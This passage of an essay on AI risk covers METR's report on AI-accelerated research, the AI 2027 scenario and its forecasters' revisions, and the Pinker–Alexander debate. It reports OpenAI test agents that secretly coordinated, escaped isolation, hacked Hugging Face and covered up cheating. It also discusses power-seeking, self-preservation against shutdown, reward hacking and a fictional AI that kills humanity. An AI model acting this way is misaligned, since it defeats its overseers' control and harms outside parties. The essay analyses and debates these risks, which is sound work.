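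Cunningham and co-authors considered the whole loop, in which AI improves research and research improves AI, and judged the feedback "not currently strong enough" for an explosion. This is compatible with METR's result, because AI could double the pace of research without accelerating it further if each improvement in the models adds too little to the next. The judgement applies only to the present, since the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work AI can do, and that has been rising.

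### What a sceptic can still maintain

METR's study makes it hard to say that AI has no real effect on AI research, or that only people selling AI believe it does. A sceptic can still say that a doubling is not an explosion. While AI is taking over tasks from people, research effort rises sharply and progress accelerates whatever the value of r. Whether the pace then keeps rising or falls back depends on r, and we can't tell which will happen from one year of data collected in the middle of this transition. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

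The industry has also nearly doubled its pace once before, in the spring of 2024, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI attributes that acceleration mainly to reasoning models. That change of method has sustained a higher pace for more than two years, which weakens the argument that a breakthrough in late 2025 couldn't explain an acceleration that lasted until the following October. The evidence that persuaded METR otherwise may be good, but it is among the material Anthropic removed.

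Faster research does not make an AI system's aims hostile, and even a full intelligence explosion would leave open Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, about whether capable systems would seek power in ways nobody intended. An explosion would bear more directly on his fifth premise, because people would have less time to notice a failure in one generation of models before that generation had built the next. Sceptics who relied on slow diffusion to provide that time should be less confident after METR's report, because all the acceleration happened inside a single company, much of it involving models that no customer had used.

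The best test of how much AI helps would compare the same researchers working with and without it. According to The Decoder, METR has said that such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise. METR's own follow-up trial had difficulty because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a company racing its competitors would be even less willing to take it away from its best researchers. The next few models will provide a cruder test. If Anthropic had a single burst of progress, its models' scores should soon rise more slowly again. If the gains are compounding, the coming year should bring more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace, without faster growth in computing power to explain it.

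## The AI 2027 scenario checked against events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others, and Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in livelier prose. They said they were aiming for accuracy and wanted people to be able to work out years later who had been right. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

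The new story follows OpenBrain, an invented company a few months ahead of its rivals:

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents work as clumsy personal assistants, while coding agents begin to change programmers' jobs |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the biggest data centres in the world |
| Early 2026 | AI starts to automate coding |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority |
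| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" |
| Later in 2027 | AI that improves itself becomes superintelligent |

The story then splits, depending on whether OpenBrain keeps using a system it suspects is misaligned. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops in time and people survive.

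Kokotajlo and colleagues regarded 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates. In one version of Lifland's model, 2027 was the most likely year for a superhuman coder, yet it arrived after February 2029 in half of the simulated futures and after 2052 in a tenth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and readers should think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", though the scenario's title doesn't convey this.

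### A curve with a date built in

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained where the scenario's dates came from. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

AI 2027's simpler forecasting method extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best public model could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes, with 80% reliability, and the forecasters estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, while Lifland thought it would need ten years on METR's tasks, because they are tidier than real work. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would keep the same pace,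 a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take longer.

These are the dates that follow from their central values, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
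| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Any length whatever | no limit | never | before December 2028 |

The last row contains the main technical objection. The series 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … never adds up to more than 45 months, so on this curve AI reaches every possible horizon, including a million years, before the end of 2028. A physicist who worked through the code in 2025 pointed out that the starting point therefore hardly matters. When someone else changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

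METR's data covered only eleven models, too few to show which curve was right. The physicist drew two smooth curves through them that were almost indistinguishable up to 2025. By 2030, one curve went to infinity while the other reached a time horizon of a few months.

Lifland preferred a second method, which starts from the date when AI masters a set of research engineering tasks called RE-Bench and then adds time for whatever those tasks leave out, such as handling very large programs or working without automatic feedback. This method relies less on one curve but needs many more guesses. At the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic's central guesses for this added time total about 33 months, Lifland's 43, and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that also took part, 75. The physicist also found that the simulation didn't use the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores, but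 used their own estimates of the date instead.

### What the forecasters corrected

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes. They admitted that a graph they had circulated did not represent their model properly, withdrew one argument for ever-quicker doublings and conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they defended including some speeding-up of the doublings, because for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They said that even without this effect, the model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. This is a reasonable defence of taking 2027 seriously, but it doesn't justify the precision of the dates.

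Lifland had also revised both methods in May 2025, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. His median for the first method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and his median for the second moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest single cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a programming error. In their example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the second method's median about nine months earlier.

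The same month, the group replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would help less with research along the way. Lifland's published forecast needed less correction than his model because he had already allowed for unknown mistakes, giving 2030 as his overall median when the model's was December 2028.

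By August 2026 the group was making the physicist's complaint itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including that people disagree about the shape of the curve and so get vastly different dates. The group now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that programmers would become dispensable when uplift reached 20. Those assumptions require a little over four doublings and give a date of May 2028. But he regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, and starting there delays the date by about two years. The new method is less sensitive to the curve's shape, but it depends on uplift, which nobody has measured well.

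### Marking their own work

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published grades for their 2025 predictions. They compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, twelve months of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months in reality.

The results behind the average varied widely. Second Thoughts noted that the average mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction. AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, and a member of the scenario's team later replied that it had since overtaken the prediction. Uplift, the help AI gives to research, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. This was the most important miss, because uplift causes the intelligence explosion in the scenario, and large data centres with little uplift would never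 produce one.

By the summer the group's working figure was 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70 to 90%. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the graders having dropped the older predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names the prediction about public interest in AI as the largest error, because the survey the group had chosen to track it showed no change. Contrary to the scenario, China had apparently not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure against hackers and insiders than OpenBrain was supposed to be by then. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was closer, with a measured gap of around four months.

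Kokotajlo uses the grades to adjust his forecast. He calculates that AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers in mid-2027 if the world keeps moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This adjustment is sensible as long as events are following the same path more slowly. But the first two years of the scenario are mostly about better products and bigger data centres, which many sceptics also expected, so a good grade on those years is only weak evidence that an intelligence explosion comes next. It would also be better if somebody outside Kokotajlo's group did the grading.

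### Later, then earlier

The group has changed its milestones, which makes its forecasts hard to compare over time. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather do all its research with AIs alone than with the best human team in the world working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) beats the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Lifland's TED-AI dates below come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, and are less certain than the other dates.

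| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder), about 2031 (TED-AI) |
| July 2025 | – | about 2033 (TED-AI) |
| January 2026 | late 2029 (automated coder) | about 2035 (TED-AI) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 (automated coder) | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (automated coder), end of 2028 (SAR) | January 2030 (automated coder), about 2030 (SAR) |
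| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

Newspapers reported the first change of direction. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had delayed its "doom timeline", and quoted Gary Marcus's description of the original as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". According to the headline of a Croatian report, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, Kokotajlo had warned that the world would end by 2027 and then changed his mind. He hadn't predicted that, and the group published a clarification later that month. But his median had moved later by more than a year. Malcolm Murray, who works on managing AI risks, told reporters that many other people had also lengthened their timelines after seeing how uneven AI's performance was.

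The dates began moving earlier again within three months, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder forward by more than a year, with a reminder that the group had promised to update in both directions. In August he moved it again, to November 2027, while Lifland stayed at January 2030. Their colleague Brendan Halstead gave his own forecast for the first time, choosing January 2029.

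### The November update

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. They started from METR's doubled pace and its guess that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, which implies a pace of 1.2 without AI, and divided 2 by 1.2. They calculated that the world was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

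This was a marked reversal of the team's earlier position. *My AI Predictions for 2027* expected to be proved right by Christmas 2027, and a member of the team had replied in the comments that they all agreed timelines were longer than that.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
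| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only simulations that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods depend on evidence from one company, and two use its employees' estimates of their own productivity. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration also implies that AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1, and a figure of 1.2 would not have been surprising.

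The last method also relies on simulations from a model that the forecasters judged to be mistaken. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Suppose that METR would find a doubling in 90% of cases where the speed-up was that large, and would mistakenly find one in 10% of cases where it wasn't. (Both figures are invented.) After METR's finding, someone who believed the model's 4% should raise it to 27%, and conclude that METR was probably mistaken. The forecasters may well be right to blame the model instead, since they had other evidence and knew how crude it was. But then it's odd to rely on the few simulations that happened to match, because they would share any omission that made the model miss the speed-up.

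This also contrasts awkwardly with February, when uplift was the prediction furthest behind schedule. The two measurements are similar, though not identical, so either AI became far more helpful to researchers in nine months or one of the estimates was far off.

Others were equally alarmed. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave three days of talks in November and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's forecast as very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at perhaps 20% that, within a year, misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of the surrounding chaos.

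Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and objected to treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He pointed out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot. He also asked what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He thought the forecasters had reacted too little before November and that some of them then made up for it all at once.

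### Is this a prophet moving his date?

Wennerberg (2026), writing the day after the update, opened *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* with the remark that the prophets had "updated their timelines". He doesn't assess the forecasts and accepts that the forecasters are sincere, but he objects that people who expected the apocalypse would be beside themselves, not "making pretty charts about it". Composure is poor evidence either way, since surgeons and pilots also stay calm when lives are at stake. The remark about timelines does deserve an answer, because the date has moved four times in twenty months.

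A forecast date that keeps moving later isn't suspicious in itself. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, her median is always about three years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes. But if ten years go by without AGI, which she gave only an 11% chance, she ought to doubt her 20% estimate.

A forecaster is learning from a failed claim, rather than rescuing it, if they said beforehand what would count against it, sometimes revise the forecast in the unwelcome direction when new evidence arrives, and record misses as misses. The Adventists who kept Samuel Snow's date but said the event had happened in heaven did none of this.

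The AI Futures Project's record is strongest on the direction of its revisions. Its forecasts moved later in 2025, which drew unfavourable headlines, and earlier in 2026. Lifland's longer record is less flattering. According to Longterm Wiki, his median for TED-AI went from about 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, five consecutive moves earlier. A forecaster who can guess the direction of his next revision should already have made it, so Lifland was probably adjusting too slowly, as Mowshowitz says people were still doing in 2026. Because his dates moved earlier, however, his record doesn't fit the charge that forecasters keep postponing a predicted catastrophe.

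The group has also handled its misses unusually well. It published the code, paid a critic, admitted an error of nine months and reported a grade of 65% that sceptics could quote. But it grades itself, and the list of predictions it grades has changed.

AI 2027 is weaker on stating in advance what would count against it. Its milestone has changed from the superhuman coder to the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and until August 2026 the forecasters hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. They now assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is reasonable, particularly for people calling for a pause, but if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, there will probably have been some pause or new rule they could blame. They could prevent that argument by saying now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many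 companies, to void the forecast.

The predictions graded so far are all about what AI can do, how much money it makes and who is building it. None is about whether a superhuman system would turn on people, so even a perfect record would mainly support Carlsmith's first premise and leave the race ending untested.

Sceptics can check Kokotajlo's forecast much sooner than Lifland's. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an automated coder would arrive by April 2030 if development went as fast as it technically could. Lifland's equivalent date was October 2070.

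## Pinker and Alexander on whether superhuman AI would harm people

No test of AI capabilities has shown whether a superhuman system would turn against people, as the AI does in the race ending of the scenario AI 2027. Steven Pinker has argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that there is little reason to expect this. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, lost patience with Pinker's posts on the subject, and the two argued about it publicly throughout the autumn.

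On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a debate "anywhere, anytime". Shapira gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience, and that bets should be about predictions people can verify. He apologised for any offence but still called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

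Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He would have liked to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He then answered Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker (2026) responded at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which has "Really? Really?" as its first heading.

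Alexander thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. He gave that figure in June 2026, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the exchange. Pinker's essay cites estimates by Alexander ranging from one in five to one in three. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. But he opposes a campaign for worried companies and countries to stop on their own, as Zvi explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that people's chances will then depend on whether the race includes companies that take alignment seriously.

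Pinker thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI, but IT之家 reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

Pinker is sceptical of numerical estimates of the risk. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, has him dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". That description fits at least one estimate, Carlsmith's, which by his own account varied with his mood. But anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions has to treat the risk as nearer to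 10% or nearer to one in a million, even if they never write the number down.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker first argues that people who predict doom wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They imagine a line running from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and extend it to a machine that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know more about the world than it has learned from observation and experiment.

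He had made a similar point before, in an email discussion with the writer Richard Hanania, which Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Hanania suggested to him that arguments about IQ had primed people to place humans, animals and machines on one scale. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*, but a factor that describes differences between people doesn't automatically apply to animals or machines.

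Alexander replies that *g* does seem to apply beyond humans. Researchers have found something like it in rats, primates and birds. AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He doesn't think his case needs any theory of intelligence, though. He argues that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything, that the same process will produce GPT-7, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability.

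Alexander mocks Pinker's argument by citing a 2017 spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which "proves" that no machine could be larger than a human. The spoof argument is that size isn't a single quantity, but a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, even if a snake can be longer than a person and much thinner.

The figure of 80% is weaker evidence of a single general ability than it looks. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age. Larger models trained on more data could likewise improve at both translation and programming without having any one ability that explains both. However, this may not matter for forecasting. If more computing power improves nearly every skill, further increases should eventually make AI better than people even at the things it does relatively badly. Alexander gives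 this argument in response to the observation that today's models are uneven.

Alexander also reminds Pinker that he has been wrong about AI progress before. In 2023, Pinker pointed to models' failure to work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that models would improve exponentially. Pinker admits that he underestimated them, which concedes much of Alexander's point.

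The second half of Pinker's argument, about knowledge, is harder to answer with a graph, because a cruise ship doesn't need to discover anything to be big. His point is close to Luuk's objection to a fast takeoff that needs new physical technology, and it has the same limit. It is a good answer to stories in which a machine develops nanotechnology in a weekend, but a weaker one to stories about hacking or fraud, where trial and error is quick.

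### Why a system might seek power without enjoying it

Pinker also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans have both because natural selection gave us both, but nothing about solving problems requires a wish to rule. *Enlightenment Now* offers women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors. (Alexander had that line of argument in mind when he complained on X that Pinker attributed fear of AI to being male.)

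Most people who worry about AI don't think that a machine becomes ambitious merely by becoming clever, which is the view Pinker's argument would refute. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defended what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is close to Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence. Pinker finds it reassuring, since people can then build intelligent systems without dangerous goals, but Bostrom is alarmed because intelligence by itself won't give a system good ones.

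The argument that such a system would seek power relies on Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final one. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and gathering resources. Even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power, a robot that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

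A simple example shows where the tendency comes from. Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so there is a 90% chance that staying on is the better choice for it. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for a large class of mathematical decision problems.

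The result is about what would be best for an agent whose goals we know nothing about. It doesn't show that a trained system will find the best course of action or that its goals will resemble a random draw. It also doesn't account for what the agent would lose by trying and failing. To use invented figures, suppose a system could get 60% of what it wants by cooperating with people and 100% by overthrowing them, but nothing if it tried and failed. Trying makes sense only if its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation gave it 99%, that chance would have to be above 99%. As systems become more capable, their chance of success goes up. So if a system behaves well today because rebellion wouldn't work, that gives us little assurance that a stronger one with the same goals would behave well.

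### How strong is the pull?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by using decision theory to work out which choices a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires would favour. He found that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance or give it more options later, and towards keeping its present desires. He found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources.

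A tendency to prefer more options doesn't produce a tendency to seek resources, because whether resources bring more options depends on the situation. They often do, but a system that people catch stealing computing power may lose every option it had. The preference for leaving less to chance could even count against a takeover, which would be an enormous gamble for any system that wasn't sure of winning.

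Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. A tendency can make an action more likely and still leave it unlikely. If one of an agent's 1,000 possible plans involves overthrowing humanity, an agent picking at random would choose that plan 0.1% of the time. A tendency that made it five times as likely would raise this to 0.5%. These numbers are invented too, and they depend on how we count plans. Someone could divide the same possibilities differently and find that half of all ambitious plans begin with getting more computers.

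Developers train AI systems to be helpful, which should make their goals safer than goals chosen at random. But developers also train them to finish long and difficult tasks despite obstacles, and people who try to stop a system may become obstacles. Gallow's argument is a strong objection to deriving catastrophe from rationality alone, but a sceptic would still need evidence about what training produces to conclude that catastrophe is unlikely. One of the tendencies Gallow does find is for a system to protect its present desires, which is awkward for sceptics because such a system will resist when its developers try to correct those desires.

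Katja Grace asks how goal-directed a system has to be before any of this applies. Systems range from a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees but does nothing to stop someone removing its battery, to an ideal agent that compares every possible plan and picks the best. People sometimes argue that capable systems will become more like the ideal agent because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. Grace accepts that there are pressures towards goal-directedness, but points out that nobody has shown how strong they are or how goal-directed a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

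She also doubts that many ordinary goals give anyone a reason to conquer the universe. She wants some good romance, for instance, but doesn't think world domination would be the best way to get it. Goals can also have deadlines, and a system whose goal is to finish a report by Friday would gain little from a plan that takes ten years.

The spread of agents since 2022 has weakened this point less than it has weakened her comparison with the thermostat, because developers still mostly give agents tasks that end. That offers some protection, though an agent may still do a lot of damage before its deadline.

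### The clever machine that misunderstands

The paperclip maximiser is easy to criticise, and Pinker has done so since *Enlightenment Now*. He argued there that the story requires its characters to be both brilliant and stupid. The engineers can build an all-powerful AI but give it control of the world without testing it. The AI can work out how to turn any material into paperclips but doesn't realise that its owners want to stay alive. He thinks a properly intelligent system would balance conflicting goals and understand what people meant.

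The usual reply is that an AI could know exactly what its developers intended and still pursue whatever goal its training had given it. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. This answers the objection that the AI would have to be stupid. The objection about the engineers was stronger, but Pinker weakened it when he admitted that he had not expected the companies to be so reckless.

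Training can go wrong in two well-known ways. A developer may reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in 2016 when it rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Or the reward may be right but the program learns the wrong goal from it. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the program often still ran to the right-hand end. In Robbins's summary, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended, and these cases show that this can happen in very simple programs.

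*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, gave sceptics a better argument than Pinker's. A language agent reasons with a language model and stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. In a simulated town that Stanford and Google researchers built that year, one character had the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party and invited the others. Nobody had written a formula for party-throwing or trained the character on thousands of parties. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that developers can give such an agent a goal in English and rely on the model's grasp of what the words mean. This avoids both the boat problem and the coin problem. People can also read the agent's plans before it carries them out.

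This has turned out to be partly right. Leading agents take instructions in ordinary language and write out much of their reasoning. But developers now also train the underlying models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which brings back the risk of rewarding the wrong thing. An agent may be given the right goal in its instructions but have learned a habit in training that conflicts with it. Its written plans help only if they match what it does and somebody reads them.

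### What OpenAI's agents did in July

For most of the argument's history, both sides had to rely on toy programs and thought experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. The agents found a way to communicate, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* adds that they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed none of this until Hugging Face contacted it.

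METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked, and that stealing the answers was a secondary motive at most.

Someone worried about misalignment can see most of the theory, on a small scale, in the agents' behaviour. The agents had a narrow goal unrelated to power, and they took access to other people's computers because it helped them reach that goal. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, acknowledges that they communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating. They did all this without being given a desire to dominate, so Pinker's distinction between intelligence and dominance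 is less reassuring than it was in 2018.

But the incident is also consistent with bad engineering. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things and had put them in an enclosure that failed to contain them. The Breakthrough Journal article finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, although it acknowledges real cause for concern. About 500 of the agents didn't take part in the attack, and nothing METR reported suggests a plan that went beyond the test. Two days before Pinker's letter, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) took the same view of another incident and called the real danger mundane. In that incident, an OpenAI agent breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurer.

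The two accounts explain different parts of the incident. Poor isolation explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them went along with something outside their task when they could. There was therefore a problem with the agents as well as with the security. The incident is good evidence that training can produce systems that break rules to reach a goal, and Carlsmith's fourth premise requires such behaviour on a far larger scale. It is only slight evidence for his fifth premise, because the agents showed no sign of wanting to keep control of anything.

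METR's investigation also supports part of what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claimed. Investigators had tens of thousands of messages to read and could form a view about the agents' motives, which would have been practically impossible with the boat program. But the investigation counts against the other part of their claim, because the agents violated instructions given in plain language.

If the problem was only one of engineering, better engineering should have fixed it. OpenAI paused some training in August and strengthened its controls, but at the end of September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI had fixed the fault by then or had decided to accept what remained of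 it.

### Will there be time to step in?

Many sceptics accept that AI systems will sometimes misbehave, but they expect people to notice and fix the problems. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". On this view, superintelligence won't arrive overnight, and people will have many chances to stop, change course or switch something off before a dangerous system exists.

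The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on any theory of what AI will want. But checkpoints only help if people recognise them, agree about what they mean and are willing to make the sacrifices that acting requires, which competition makes larger. As with the argument from slow diffusion, a system that behaved well until it was powerful would give people no sign that they had reached a checkpoint.

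Having many opportunities to respond helps a good deal if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose there will be five clear warnings, each with a 50% chance of provoking an adequate response. The chance that people miss all five is about 3%. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the race between companies or countries is so fierce that nobody will respond to any warning. The chance of missing all five then rises to more than 22%, and adding another five warnings would barely lower it. Sceptics who count checkpoints usually have the first calculation in mind, and their opponents usually have the second.

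The July incident was a checkpoint in this sense, and the record is mixed. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm and disclosed the break-in on the 16th, but OpenAI established only on the 20th that its own agents, which it was running in a test, were probably responsible. Still, people did find out, investigators published what they learned, and OpenAI delayed work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue. A sceptic can fairly say that safety improves this way in other industries. The incident would be less reassuring if the next such group of agents could hide well enough that the victim didn't notice them.

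Robbins also reports Pinker's argument that AI runs on chips that people make and power that people generate, a dependence Pinker treats as insurance against an apocalypse. It is a real obstacle to a sudden takeover, because a system that killed everyone in 2026 would stop running soon afterwards, when the power stations failed. But a system capable of planning would foresee this, and in the AI 2027 scenario it waits until it has its own factories and robots before it kills anyone. Alexander expects people to hand over that control voluntarily, because it will be profitable. If so, the protection will weaken gradually, as robots take over mines, factories and power stations, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow diffusion apply especially to heavy machinery.

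Some sceptics think the scenario is too fanciful for this kind of analysis. In Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan compares extinction by AI to a hostile alien landing, a risk he can't rule out but that nobody spends time worrying about. He blames science fiction for the fear. His comparison leaves out that companies are deliberately trying to build advanced AI.

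### Does talk of doom make things worse?

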